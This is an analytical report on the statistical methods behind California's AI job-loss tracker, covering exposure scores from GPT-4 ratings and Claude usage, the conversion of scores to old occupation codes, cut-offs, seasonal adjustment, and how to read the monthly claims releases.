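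The data also leave out business accounts and companies that build Claude into their own software, which is a serious gap for a tracker of job losses. The data would include a customer service representative who asked Claude for help with a difficult e-mail, but would probably miss an insurer that replaced its call centre with an automated system, because the insurer would be likely to use a business product.

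Handa and colleagues classified 23% of the conversations as non-work and 5–10% as coursework. They kept these because most still matched an occupation's tasks, so a person using Claude to plan their own diet adds to the score for dietitians. They also found that people worked with Claude in 57% of conversations, for example to improve a draft or learn something, and handed the task over in 43%. The tracker's observed score counts both kinds equally, although handing over tasks seems more likely to put someone out of work.

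### The rerun with newer data

The Policy Lab answers these criticisms with a second calculation that uses a newer score. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure that corrects several of the problems. It counts only work-related use and includes use by companies that build Claude into their own systems. Tasks that AI automates count in full, and tasks in which it assists a person count half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

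This measure shows how much of an occupation's work Claude covers, not the occupation's share of all Claude use. Programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have 67% coverage, although they accounted for only 0.02% of Claude use on the older score. Across computer and mathematical occupations, Claude covers 33% of tasks, while language models could in theory speed up 94%, which supports the claim that use is well below potential.

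As a robustness check, Hyman and colleagues sorted the claims again with the March 2026 scores and found no break in the trend for any exposure group through May 2026. The main statewide result therefore doesn't depend on a week of chats from 2024. They still use the older score as their main observed score.

The newer measure still depends on the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues show from its formula that a task counts only if its 2023 rating was at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 rated 0 adds nothing to the score, however often people now use Claude for it.

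This filter excludes little so far. Anthropic found that only about 3% of Claude use was on tasks rated 0 in 2023, which also suggests that the old ratings were a fair guide to what people would use AI for. But the filter will matter more if AI becomes useful for tasks that looked out of reach in 2023, and an early warning system most needs to detect those changes. The rerun is also still limited to data from Claude.

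### How well exposure scores predict job loss

Even an accurate exposure score might predict poorly who loses a job. *AI Exposure Predicts Unemployment Risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) tests this most directly. It uses monthly records from every state's unemployment insurance office from 2010 to 2020 to estimate how likely people in each occupation were to become unemployed. It then checks whether AI exposure scores predicted the differences between occupations.

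Individual scores predicted unemployment risk poorly. A combination of several scores did much better, explaining an additional 18% of the variation in risk beyond education, skills, season and region. The researchers conclude that different scores capture different aspects of exposure, and that studies using only one will misrepresent AI's effects. The tracker has two scores but does not combine them. The study's data end before ChatGPT's release, so it tests how well exposure scores predicted unemployment in general, not whether language models have caused any.

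Exposure scores are only a moderate guide to how many workers in an occupation use AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several exposure measures into a corrected score and compares it with a 2024 survey of workers. Across 333 occupations, the score's rank correlation with the share of workers who reported using AI was 0.28. Use can lag behind what AI can do, and 2024 was still early in its adoption, but a score only loosely related to use is unlikely to closely match job losses caused by that use.

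Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. They found no such relationship for the 2023 potential score alone. This modestly supports including actual use in a score, although the projections could be wrong. In national survey data, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022.

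Exposure scores can also predict changes that have nothing to do with AI, because exposed occupations have other things in common, such as that many can be done from home. Henseke and colleagues found that new British job advertisements fell in more exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of nine AI models had rated the tasks. When they allowed remote-capable jobs to follow their own trend, the estimated effect of exposure turned positive for seven of the nine models and was close to zero on average. The end of a boom in remote work could therefore explain the fall.

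Interest rates are another possible explanation. Frank and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records up to October 2025 and found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The rise followed the increase in interest rates. Once the researchers accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. The pattern was similar with other exposure scores, including one based on Claude use, so a better score would not have solved the problem.

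California was one of a few exceptions, because unemployment risk in its computer and mathematical occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. The researchers accept that timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from AI, but their data for the state are patchy and cover only 22 broad occupational groups.

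## Matching the scores to claimants' occupations

Both exposure scores apply to occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the system that federal statistical agencies use. California's claims records use an older system, from the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991). The Policy Lab therefore has to convert the scores before attaching them to claims, and the conversion loses detail.

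### An old list of jobs

The Department of Labor first published the dictionary in 1939 and last revised it in 1991. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classifying jobs*, the dictionary has more than 12,000 job titles, while the SOC has just over 800 occupations and changes every eight to ten years. The department has since replaced the dictionary with O*NET, the database behind the exposure scores. According to *Status of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the department keeps a copy of the dictionary online mainly because Social Security disability cases still rely on it.

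Each title in the dictionary has a nine-digit code, but the tracker's claims data have only the first three digits, which identify a group of related jobs. The 12,000 titles are therefore combined into several hundred groups. Codes that start with 2 are for clerical and sales jobs, and those that start with 21 are for "computing and account-recording" jobs. Code 219 covers the jobs in that division that don't fit any of its other groups.

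Few of those groups are for technology jobs. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles' *Occupational Categories, Divisions, and Groups* lists five computer-related groups among the professional and technical occupations: systems analysis and programming, data communications and networks, user support, technical support, and other computer-related jobs. A separate clerical group covers operators of computers and related equipment. The textile division has nine groups, and telegraph operators have their own group. Web developers, data scientists and cloud engineers don't, so they have to choose the closest one. Two people with the same job may choose differently and get different scores.

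Many of the job descriptions date from before 1991. Several entries in code 219 are from 1977, including one for planimeter operators, who measured plots of land on aerial photographs. These descriptions don't affect the scores directly, because the scores come from O*NET's more recent task lists. The dictionary's age still matters, because its codes determine which modern jobs share a score.

### Converting the scores

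Hyman and colleagues convert the scores in four steps:

1. They move the potential scores from the 2018 edition of the SOC to the 2010 edition. The observed scores already use the 2010 edition.
2. They use a crosswalk, a table that links the codes in one system to those in another, to find every SOC occupation that corresponds to a three-digit dictionary code. O*NET publishes the crosswalk.
3. They average the scores of those occupations, giving more weight to the ones that employed more people in California in May 2021.
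4. They give the average to every claimant with that dictionary code.

The researchers weight by employment because a claimant whose code covers several occupations is most likely to come from the largest of them. In a simple average for code 219, California's 440 umpires and other sports officials would count as much as its 274,700 general office clerks. Counts of workers by dictionary code would make better weights, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics says they are no longer available.

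The weights date from May 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so they don't reflect any effect it had on employment. They are also fixed, so each code's score is the same every month and any change in the tracker's figures must come from the claims.

A weakness of the method is that each weight includes everyone in the SOC occupation, even people whose jobs belong under a different dictionary code. Bookkeepers have their own dictionary group, code 210, but all 170,580 of them also count towards the score for code 219.

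### The example of code 219

Hyman and colleagues use code 219 to illustrate the calculation. The table lists the code's seven largest occupations separately and combines the other nine. An occupation's contribution is its score multiplied by its share of employment.

| SOC occupation | Potential score | California employment, May 2021 | Share of employment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 0.576 | 274,700 | 20.7% | 0.119 |
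| Stock clerks and order fillers | 0.182 | 261,130 | 19.7% | 0.036 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.644 | 172,560 | 13.0% | 0.084 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.802 | 170,580 | 12.9% | 0.103 |
| Supervisors of office staff | 0.490 | 153,650 | 11.6% | 0.057 |
| Shipping, receiving and traffic clerks | 0.500 | 87,880 | 6.6% | 0.033 |
| Billing, cost and rate clerks | 0.774 | 55,620 | 4.2% | 0.032 |
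| Nine other occupations | 0.610 (average) | 148,830 | 11.2% | 0.069 |
| **Code 219** | **0.533** | **1,324,950** | **100%** | **0.533** |

The appendix text refers to fifteen occupations, but the table lists sixteen, with stock clerks at the bottom, out of numerical order. The published score of 0.533 is correct only if the calculation includes stock clerks.

High potential exposure starts at 0.49, so every claim under code 219 counts as high exposure. That includes claims from laid-off stock clerks, although their own score of 0.182 would put them near the bottom of the moderate group. Without stock clerks, the code would score about 0.62. If they made up 30% of its employment instead of 20%, the score would fall to just under 0.49, and every claim under the code would count as moderate, including those from secretaries and bookkeepers.

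Most stock clerks probably don't belong in code 219. The dictionary puts people who receive, store and ship goods in code 222, and reserves code 219 for workers such as the "stock control clerk", who keeps inventory records. The crosswalk probably links all stock clerks to code 219 because of a few record-keeping titles like this one. The newer SOC classifies the job as physical work. O*NET OnLine redirects the old code for warehouse stock clerks to "Stockers and Order Fillers", a transportation and material-moving occupation.

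A stock clerk who files under code 222 probably counts as moderate exposure, because that code would score about 0.26 if it contained only shipping clerks and stock clerks. The same job can therefore count as high or moderate exposure, depending on which code the claimant chooses.

If most stock clerks choose code 222, the more common error in code 219 is that its office workers get a score of 0.533, which is too low. They would count as high exposure with the correct score too, but the error lowers the mean exposure score on the dashboard.

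### What the averages hide

Because everyone under a code has the same score, the tracker can't detect a shift from one occupation to another within it. Suppose that in one month 400 more bookkeepers than usual and 400 fewer stock clerks file under code 219. If the tracker used each occupation's own score, high-exposure claims would rise by 400 and moderate-exposure claims would fall by 400, but its actual counts would stay the same.

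Averaging also makes the exposure groups more alike. A highly exposed occupation may fall in the moderate group because it shares a code with larger, less exposed ones, and less exposed occupations can fall in the high group, as stock clerks do.

Suppose AI raises layoffs by 20% in exposed occupations and has no effect on others. If every claim were sorted into the right group, high-exposure claims would rise by 20% and moderate-exposure claims would stay the same. But if a tenth of the claims in the high group came from unaffected occupations, and a tenth of those in the moderate group came from affected ones, the increases would be 18% and 2%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 20 percentage points to 16. The gap narrows further when claimants choose the wrong occupation on the form.

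This makes a small effect of AI harder to detect, so a flat trend in the tracker is weaker evidence against AI job losses than it would be with detailed occupation codes. Averaging can also create a false signal. If a retailer closed a warehouse for reasons unrelated to AI and 500 stock clerks filed under code 219, high-exposure claims would rise by 500.

One advantage of averaging is that it limits the effect of strange scores in small occupations. Statistical assistants have an implausibly high share of Claude use, but California has so few of them that they add less than 0.001 to the observed score of code 219.

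### High, moderate and low exposure

The Policy Lab then sorts the dictionary codes into three groups using fixed cut-offs. The table shows the cut-offs and the share of 2023–25 initial claims in each group.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential score | Below 0.12 | 0.12–0.48 | 0.49 or higher |
| Share of claims | 30.2% | 39.6% | 30.3% |
| Observed score | Below 0.011 | 0.011–0.106 | 0.107 or higher |
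| Share of claims | 13% | 49% | 38% |

"High exposure" means high compared with other occupations. If the observed scores are percentages, as they appear to be, an occupation needs only about 0.1% of all Claude use to qualify. That is slightly less than the average occupation's share, because a few occupations, such as programmers, account for so much of the total.

When the researchers reran the analysis with Anthropic's March 2026 scores, the high group started at 0.096, or just under 10% of an occupation's work, and the low group contained only occupations with a score of zero.

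The number of high-exposure claims depends heavily on which score is used. For October 2026, the California Policy Lab reported a three-month average of about 49,800 on the potential measure and 64,500 on the observed measure. Both figures come from the same claims, so the difference of 14,700 comes entirely from the choice of score. Judging whether high-exposure claims are rising requires comparing figures from the same measure over time.

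On the observed measure, the cut-off between the low and moderate groups doesn't separate claimants very well, at least by education. People with no more than a high school education file 56.0% of new claims in the low group, 56.2% in the moderate group and 26.6% in the high group. On the potential measure, their share falls steadily from the low group to the high group. Comparisons between high- and low-exposure claims on the observed measure also rely on a small low group, which has only 13% of claims.

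Any cut-off also puts some similar scores in different groups. A code that scores 0.48 is in the moderate group with codes that score 0.12, while one that scores 0.49 is in the high group with codes close to 1. The mean exposure score avoids this problem because it uses each claimant's score directly.

### A quarter of what?

The technical appendix defines the high group as the top 25% of claims, while the FAQ defines it as the top 25% of occupations. The main report and the dashboard refer only to the top 25% of "scores". The share of claims in each group suggests that the appendix is wrong.

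Ranking claims wouldn't put exactly a quarter of them in each of the high and low groups, because all claims under a code have the same score and have to stay together. But this is unlikely to explain why the high observed group has 38% of claims and the low group has only 13%. A single code at the cut-off would need to account for at least 13% of all claims to explain the first figure, and another would need to account for at least 12% to explain the second, yet there are several hundred codes.

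Ties can't explain the size of the low potential group. If 0.12 marked the bottom quarter of claims, no more than 25% of them could score below it, but 30.2% did in 2023–25. Setting the cut-off from 2017–19 claims wouldn't explain this either, because Hyman and colleagues report an even higher share, 31.1%, for that period.

The researchers probably ranked occupations without weighting them by number of claims. It is unclear whether they ranked SOC occupations or dictionary codes, and whether larger occupations counted for more.

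The tracker can work with either kind of ranking as long as the cut-offs stay fixed. If the Policy Lab ranked the claims again every month and put the top 25% in the high group, that group's share would always be about 25%, even during a wave of AI layoffs. With fixed cut-offs the share can change, and on the potential measure it rose from 27.8% in 2017–19 to 30.3% in 2023–25, an increase the researchers describe as not statistically significant.

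The uncertainty matters more for the size of the groups. The 38% share on the observed measure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for exposure, so it doesn't show that AI threatens 38% of claimants' occupations. It also doesn't show that exposed workers are especially likely to lose their jobs. To judge whether exposed workers are over-represented among claimants, the researchers would need to compare the group's share of claims with its share of employment.

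### Testing stricter cut-offs

Hyman and colleagues tested whether the trend in high-exposure claims depends on the cut-off of 0.49. They repeated the count with three stricter cut-offs on the potential measure: 0.58 for the top 10%, 0.67 for the top 5% and 0.89 for the top 1%. They plotted claims for all four groups from January 2022 to May 2026, setting each group's November 2022 claims to 100 for comparison. The groups with stricter cut-offs had sharper spikes but the same overall trend.

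The test answers the reasonable objection that code 219 and other codes scoring only slightly above 0.49 could have hidden a rise in claims from the most exposed occupations in the tracker's main result. A large and lasting rise should have appeared more clearly with the stricter cut-offs, and it did not.

The spikes are harder to interpret. They could come from layoffs in occupations where AI can do most of the work, which the tracker is meant to detect. But small groups also fluctuate more. If the top 1% means 1% of claims, the group has about 1,650 claims a month. A single layoff that led to 500 claims would increase that number by 30%, compared with only 1% for the main high group, which has roughly 50,000 claims. The researchers compare the lines by eye and don't test whether the spikes are larger than expected by chance.

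The researchers also left several choices untested. They didn't try a looser cut-off, which would show whether claims were rising in occupations just below 0.49. They didn't vary the low cut-off of 0.12, although several of their analyses compare high-exposure claims with low-exposure ones. They tested only the potential measure, even though the high group's share of claims is furthest from 25% on the observed measure. They tested only the statewide trend, so the results don't show whether the increases among graduates and in the Bay Area depend on the cut-off.

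A different cut-off can't correct the averaging either, because the researchers used the same dictionary codes throughout. At a cut-off of 0.58, code 219 drops out of the high group because its score is 0.533. Without stock clerks, it would score 0.62 and stay in the group, along with the claims of its secretaries and bookkeepers.

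## Building and reading the monthly figures

Once each claim has an exposure score, the Policy Lab counts the claims in each group for every month. The raw counts vary with the seasons and the calendar, so the Policy Lab averages them over three months. It also converts some of them to an index and leaves the worst of the pandemic out of its charts. Since September 2026, it has also adjusted some figures for the time of year.

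### The three-month average

The tracker's main figures are the mean of the latest three months. The October 2026 average, for example, combines August, September and October. A month later November comes in and August drops out, while September and October stay. The change in the average therefore depends on only two months:

change in the average = (newest month − month that drops out) ÷ 3

Averaging removes a lot of noise but also delays warnings. Suppose high-exposure claims jump from 50,000 a month to 56,000 and stay there. The three-month average rises to 52,000 in the first month and 54,000 in the second, and reaches 56,000 only in the third. If the jump lasts just one month, the average stays at 52,000 for three months and then falls back to 50,000. That fall would look like an improvement, although claims had not changed in the latest month.

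Some months have four claim weeks and others have five, so the averages don't always cover the same number of weeks. The averages for June through September 2026 each cover 13 weeks, but the October average covers 14 because August and October both had five claim weeks. Even if people had filed the same number of claims every week, the unadjusted October average would have been 7.7% higher than September's.

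### The index and the pandemic gap

The statewide charts show numbers of claims. To compare groups of very different sizes, Hyman and colleagues use an index that sets each group's November 2022 claims to 100. A group with 10,000 claims then and 12,000 now has an index of 120. The November 2022 base is a three-month average covering September to November, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release on 30 November.

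An index depends heavily on its base. If the base of 10,000 claims was unusually low for the group, a more typical base of 11,000 would give the same 12,000 claims an index of 109 instead of 120. A July value also compares a summer average with an autumn one, so part of any difference may be seasonal. The index doesn't show the size of the group either, since an increase from 1,000 claims to 1,200 looks the same as one from 50,000 to 60,000.

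The charts leave out the pandemic months from March 2020 to January 2022, so only ten months, February to November 2022, fall between the gap and ChatGPT's release. Those months are a poor guide to normal claims just before the release because the labour market was still recovering. The first few averages after the gap may also include pandemic claims. The average for February 2022, for example, would include December 2021 and January 2022 unless the researchers left those months out of the calculation as well as the charts.

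To see a longer period of normal conditions, readers have to go back to 2019 in the charts or 2017 in the spreadsheet. Those years are a distant comparison for 2026, and much besides AI has changed since then.

### Seasonal adjustment

Seasonal adjustment removes the part of a change that usually happens at that time of year. Statisticians use past years to estimate how far each month tends to be above or below average, then correct the new figure by that amount. If claims are normally 10% above average in July, a July count of 55,000 becomes 50,000.

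Seasonal adjustment can turn a rise into a fall. In the week ending 4 July 2026, unadjusted national unemployment claims rose by 9,967, or 4.6%, to 224,583 (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The usual seasonal pattern would have produced a rise of 5.3%, so the increase amounts to a fall of about 0.7% after adjustment.

The California Policy Lab introduced seasonal adjustment in stages. Its June report relied on the three-month average alone, and its release for July did not mention adjustment. The release for August, due on 17 September, was the first to include the words "seasonally adjusted", but only in its opening statement about the direction of claims. The averages below that statement were probably unadjusted, because they are continuous with those in the July and September releases, and the Lab states in footnotes that the September averages are not seasonally adjusted. The October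 release, due on 12 November, is the first with adjusted averages.

The tracker's page doesn't explain how the researchers adjust for seasonal patterns. The method matters because they have few normal years from which to estimate those patterns. The records begin in 2017 and the pandemic distorts almost two years of them, which leaves about eight usable Octobers, including the latest. With so few, one unusual year can change the estimate a lot. For instance, high-exposure claims peaked in July 2023, and a simple method could treat part of that peak as normal for July. The adjusted figures for later Julys would then be too low.

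It is also unclear whether the adjustment accounts for the number of weeks in a month. Using the same seasonal effect for all Octobers would not fully account for it, because some Octobers have four weeks and others have five. If the extra week still affects the October 2026 average, the underlying fall in claims was larger than the published fall.

### The statewide result to May 2026

The June report found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. On the potential measure, Hyman and colleagues describe claims from the high-, moderate- and low-exposure groups as moving "roughly in parallel" from 2019 to May 2026, with no strong divergence after ChatGPT's release. The moderate group had the most claims throughout. The observed measure groups the claims differently, but the number in each group also stayed fairly steady after the release.

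High-exposure claims rose in the middle of 2022 and again in the middle of 2023. The researchers consider both increases seasonal, though they don't publish an estimate of the seasonal pattern. A rise that recurs every summer is weak evidence of AI layoffs, and the 2022 increase came before ChatGPT was released. But the researchers also see the July 2023 peak as part of a lasting rise among graduates, so at least some of the 2023 increase was probably not seasonal.

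The report describes the change in claims with varying strength. It refers to "no evidence of rising" claims in a heading, rules out a "surge" in the text below, and later mentions a "slight statewide rise" in high-exposure claims that reflects larger rises in particular groups. These descriptions are consistent only if "rising" means rising a lot. Hyman's summary in the California Policy Lab's press release, "we are not seeing evidence of large-scale AI-related layoffs", is the safest version because it doesn't imply that claims were flat.

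The share of claims in each group also changed a little. The table uses the potential measure.

| Exposure group | 2017–19 | 2023–25 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.1% | 30.2% | −0.9 |
| Moderate | 41.0% | 39.6% | −1.4 |
| High | 27.8% | 30.3% | +2.5 |

An increase of 2.5 percentage points is modest but not trivial. With about 165,000 total claims a month, that is roughly 4,000 more high-exposure claims a month than at the old share.

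Much of the increase may have come in 2023. In their discussion of industries, Hyman and colleagues note that the high-exposure share in 2022 was similar to its 2017–19 level, rose from 2022 to 2023 in a handful of industries, and has mostly been stable. AI could explain that timing, but so could the layoffs that followed the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom. If AI's effect were growing steadily, the share should have kept rising after 2023.

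### Is the rise statistically significant?

The researchers write that the high-exposure share has not increased by a statistically significant amount since before the pandemic. This normally means that a test found any increase small enough to be due to chance. Neither the main report nor the technical appendix shows such a test or gives a margin of error for the share.

Whether a rise in the share is statistically significant could depend on the choice of test. The relevant uncertainty is how much the share moves from year to year for ordinary reasons, such as a bad season for construction. A test that treats the claims as a random sample, as a pollster treats survey answers, isn't very useful because the tracker counts nearly every claim. With roughly six million claims in 2023–25, the margin of error in that test would be a few hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise of 2.5 points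 would be overwhelmingly significant.

A more suitable test would compare the three yearly shares from before the pandemic with the three from after ChatGPT's release. A rise of 2.5 points would be significant by the conventional test if the shares within each period typically varied by 1 point, but not if they typically varied by 1.5 points. The researchers could use monthly figures to get more observations, but neighbouring months tend to move together, so 36 months contain much less information than 36 independent measurements. Neighbouring three-month averages even share two of their three months.

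The appendix does discuss statistical uncertainty for a different set of results, the comparisons between groups of workers. Hyman and colleagues explain that they have one figure for each group in each month, and that their model reproduces every figure exactly. This leaves no unexplained variation from which to estimate a conventional standard error (the usual measure of chance variation), so they call the results a descriptive accounting exercise. This does not rule out a separate test of the share, but it makes the missing details more noticeable.

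Without those details, the statement is best read as the researchers' judgement that the rise is small compared with the usual swings. It is not evidence that the share stayed the same, because a test with only a few years of data on each side could easily miss a real increase of this size.

### The missing employment figures

The tracker does not divide claims by the number of people employed in each exposure group, so it shows how many people file but not how likely workers in each group are to lose their jobs. The June report sometimes refers to "claim rates", but its charts show counts, indexes and shares of claims.

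The difference matters when the number of workers changes. Suppose 5 million people work in high-exposure occupations and 1% of them file in a month, producing 50,000 claims. If employment in those occupations grows by 10% and the risk stays at 1%, claims rise to 55,000. The tracker would show a 10% increase even though jobs in those occupations were no less secure.

The opposite case is more worrying for an early warning system. If employers respond to AI by not replacing people who leave, the high-exposure workforce shrinks. If it fell from 5 million to 4.5 million while the monthly risk of filing a claim rose from 1% to 1.1%, monthly claims would fall from 50,000 to 49,500, even though the remaining workers had become more likely to lose their jobs.

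The same problem affects the change in the high-exposure share. A rise from 27.8% to 30.3% is a relative increase of about 9%. If high-exposure occupations' share of California employment also grew by about 9% over the same period, that alone could explain the rise. If their share of employment fell, the risk to exposed workers grew by more than the change in claims indicates.

The Policy Lab already uses employment figures for detailed occupations, but only those for May 2021, and only to weight the exposure scores. Calculating a monthly rate would be harder because the claims use the old dictionary codes, which have no matching employment counts, so the researchers would have to estimate how many people work under each code. An approximate yearly rate would still show whether the change in the share since 2017–19 came from a larger exposed workforce or a higher risk of job loss.

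### The monthly releases

The table lists the three-month averages of high-exposure claims in every release up to 5 December 2026. The dates come from the Policy Lab's schedule.

| Data month | Release date | Potential measure | Observed measure | Seasonally adjusted averages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 24 July | 52,300 | 70,300 | Probably not |
| July 2026 | 13 August | 52,300 to 52,800 (+1.0%) | 70,300 to 72,500 (+3.1%) | Probably not |
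| August 2026 | 17 September | 52,800 to 52,200 (−1.2%) | 72,500 to 71,800 (−1.0%) | Probably not |
| September 2026 | 15 October | 52,200 to 49,900 (−4.4%) | 71,800 to 65,300 (−9.1%) | No |
| October 2026 | 12 November | 50,500 to 49,800 (−1.3%) | 65,800 to 64,500 (−2.0%) | Yes |

The June figures come from the July release, which uses them as its starting point. The Policy Lab's page has notes for July to October but none for June, so the published notes don't include the change from May to June. The California Employment Development Department's blog post of 24 July, the day the June data were due, introduced the tracker but gave no figures.

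None of these releases shows a surge. The unadjusted averages rose slightly in July and then fell, and the adjusted averages fell in October. But the notes cover only the number of high-exposure claims, not the group's share of all claims or the number from other groups. If high-exposure claims fell by 4% while all other claims fell by 8%, the high-exposure share would rise. Readers need the dashboard or the spreadsheet to check the share.

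The adjusted and unadjusted figures aren't comparable. On the potential measure, the October release shows a fall of 700, from an adjusted September average of 50,500 to 49,800. Comparing 49,800 with the unadjusted 49,900 at the end of the September release would give a fall of only 100. The gap of 600 between the two September figures could come from the seasonal adjustment, data revisions, or both.

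### How a small change in the average can hide a large one

Multiplying the month-to-month change in the three-month average by three gives the newest month's figure minus the figure for the month that drops out.

| Release | Months compared | Potential measure | Observed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | July minus April | +1,500 | +6,600 |
| August | August minus May | −1,800 | −2,100 |
| September | September minus June | −6,900 | −19,500 |
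| October (adjusted) | October minus July | −2,100 | −3,900 |

The published averages are rounded to the nearest hundred, so each result could be off by up to 300 claims, and later revisions could change it further.

In the September release, the average on the potential measure fell by 2,300, which means that September had about 6,900 fewer high-exposure claims than June. On the observed measure, September had about 19,500 fewer, more than a quarter of the August average. The release gives the falls in the averages as 4.4% and 9.1%, which makes the change between June and September look much smaller.

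Much of this decline may be seasonal. High-exposure claims had peaks around July in both 2022 and 2023, and by September the average no longer included June. The length of the months doesn't explain the decline, because June and September both had four weeks.

The school calendar could explain why the observed measure fell so much further. Education ranks second among California's industries for its share of high-exposure claims on the observed measure, but tenth on the potential measure. If school and college staff file more claims when the academic year ends in June, the observed measure would rise more in early summer and fall more when June drops out. The observed measure did rise more in July, which fits this explanation, but the monthly notes have no industry figures to confirm it.

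### Why the September release described an increase

The California Policy Lab's September release, published on 15 October, first reports that seasonally adjusted high-exposure claims rose modestly from the previous month. It then gives averages that fell by 4.4% and 9.1%, with footnotes explaining that these are unadjusted. A reader who sees only one of these results could report either a rise or a sharp fall in claims.

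Both statements can be true, possibly because the opening sentence compares September with August, while the change in the three-month average depends on the difference between September and June. In an invented example that matches the published averages of 52,200 and 49,900, there were 56,000 high-exposure claims in June, 52,000 in July, 48,600 in August and 49,100 in September. September is 500 above August, but the average falls by 2,300 because September replaces June, which was 6,900 higher.

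Seasonal adjustment is another possible reason. August had five weeks and September had four, so the unadjusted monthly count would fall by 20% even if the weekly flow were steady. Adjusting for this could easily turn a fall in the unadjusted count into a small increase.

The opening sentence may instead refer to the adjusted three-month average, as the October release does. It gives September's adjusted average on the potential measure as 50,500. If that was an increase from August, the adjusted August average was below 50,500, more than 1,700 below the unadjusted 52,200. This is plausible if claims are usually high from June to August.

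Whichever explanation is correct, the fall in the unadjusted averages is not good evidence that exposed workers' prospects improved in September. The Policy Lab reported an increase but did not publish its size, so the increase isn't good evidence that their prospects worsened either.

### What counts as an unusual change

All four monthly notes describe the latest change as "within the range of recent historical fluctuations". The Policy Lab does not define this range or specify in the notes which years count as recent. The range could run from the largest fall to the largest rise since the pandemic, or it could cover only the changes seen in most months.

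The choice of years could make a large difference. If the range included 2023, when high-exposure claims rose, another rise of the same size would count as normal. That would be a mistake if the 2023 rise was itself an early effect of AI. A range based only on quieter years would be narrower and would produce more warnings, some of them false.

Even with a well-defined normal range, the monthly notes are poorly suited to detecting gradual growth because they compare each average only with the one before. If high-exposure claims grew by 1% every month, each release could accurately describe the increase as within the normal range, but claims would be almost 13% higher after a year.

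The tracker has no published warning threshold, whether a number of claims, a share or a length of time. There is none in the California Policy Lab's FAQ or on the California Employment Development Department's page for the tracker. In the FAQ, the Lab advises reading the tracker alongside other evidence.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to judgement, because the series is short and noisy, and a single large layoff or a change in seasonal work could push it past a fixed threshold. But without a rule set in advance, the researchers and the state decide what counts as unusual after seeing the data. They could explain away a worrying rise or present an ordinary one as a crisis. The Policy Lab could reduce both risks by publishing the range it already refers to and stating how long claims would have to stay above it before the researchers considered the change a warning.

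### How to read a new release

The release for November 2026, due on 17 December, is a useful example, because some of the calendar effects are already known.

1. **Check the type of average.** If the new figures are seasonally adjusted, compare them with the October averages of 49,800 on the potential measure and 64,500 on the observed measure. If the release starts from different October figures, the Policy Lab has revised the data or changed the adjustment.
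2. **Multiply the change by three.** The result is the difference between November and August, not between November and October. A rise of 1,000 in the average would mean about 3,000 more claims in November than in August.
3. **Count the weeks.** August had five and November has four, so the new average covers 13 weeks instead of 14. With a steady weekly flow, an unadjusted average would fall by about 7%. A seasonally adjusted average may still contain part of this effect.
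4. **Look at the other exposure groups.** The dashboard shows whether claims from low- and moderate-exposure occupations moved in the same way. If all three groups rose together, a general downturn or the season is a more likely explanation than AI.
5. **Compare the same months in different years.** The spreadsheet has the figures for September to November 2025. That period also contained 13 weeks, so the comparison avoids both the calendar problem and most of the seasonal one.
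6. **Compare the two measures.** A rise on both is less likely to come from the way one of them scores a few occupations. It still isn't independent confirmation, because both measures use the same claims.
7. **Wait for three more releases before calling a rise lasting.** The average for February 2027 will cover December to February, so it will be the first without November. If it is still high, a single bad November cannot be the explanation.

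## Comparing groups of workers to separate AI from other causes

The statewide count can't separate layoffs caused by AI from other layoffs in the same occupations, so the researchers compare groups of workers. If AI is replacing people, claims should have risen more since late 2022 in exposed occupations than among similar workers in less exposed ones. They did rise more among graduates, Bay Area residents and people from technology industries, but these groups also had other reasons to lose jobs during that period.

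### Why the cause of a layoff is hard to establish

The claims records include a claimant's occupation and employer but not the employer's reasons for the layoff. New York now asks companies directly, when they file notice of a mass layoff, whether AI was among the reasons. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none attributed cuts to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow* (2026). Labour experts quoted in the article consider the data incomplete because it relies on companies' own reports.

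Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a particular job loss. Suppose an insurer cuts 100 customer service jobs after its sales fall and it installs an AI system to answer routine calls. Without the AI system, it would have cut only 40. AI accounts for 60 of the 100 job losses, but nobody can say which 60 people would have stayed. The California Policy Lab accepts that no existing dataset can show what caused a particular job loss, and in a case like this, a better dataset might not either.

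Researchers can still estimate AI's total effect across many workers. Medical studies established that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers, without identifying which smokers would have stayed healthy if they had never smoked. The tracker's researchers try a similar comparison between workers who are more exposed to AI and workers who are less exposed.

Results so far differ by data source. Semafor's *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (2026) describes measuring AI-related job cuts as "difficult — and contradictory". For example, it contrasts the tracker's rising claims among exposed workers with research by the financial technology company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio, which found that companies adopting AI heavily had increased hiring. Both findings could be true, because a company can hire more people than it lays off, and some laid-off workers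 may come from companies that hardly use AI.

### How the comparison works

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The researchers take the change in one group's claims since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and subtract the change in a comparison group's claims over the same period. The table shows an invented example.

| | November 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-exposure claims | 10,000 (index 100) | 15,000 (index 150) |
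| Low-exposure claims | 4,000 (index 100) | 4,800 (index 120) |
| Gap between the indices | 0 | 30 |

High-exposure claims rose by 50% and low-exposure claims by 20%, so the estimate is 30 percentage points. If high-exposure claims had also risen by 20%, there would have been 12,000 in July instead of 15,000.

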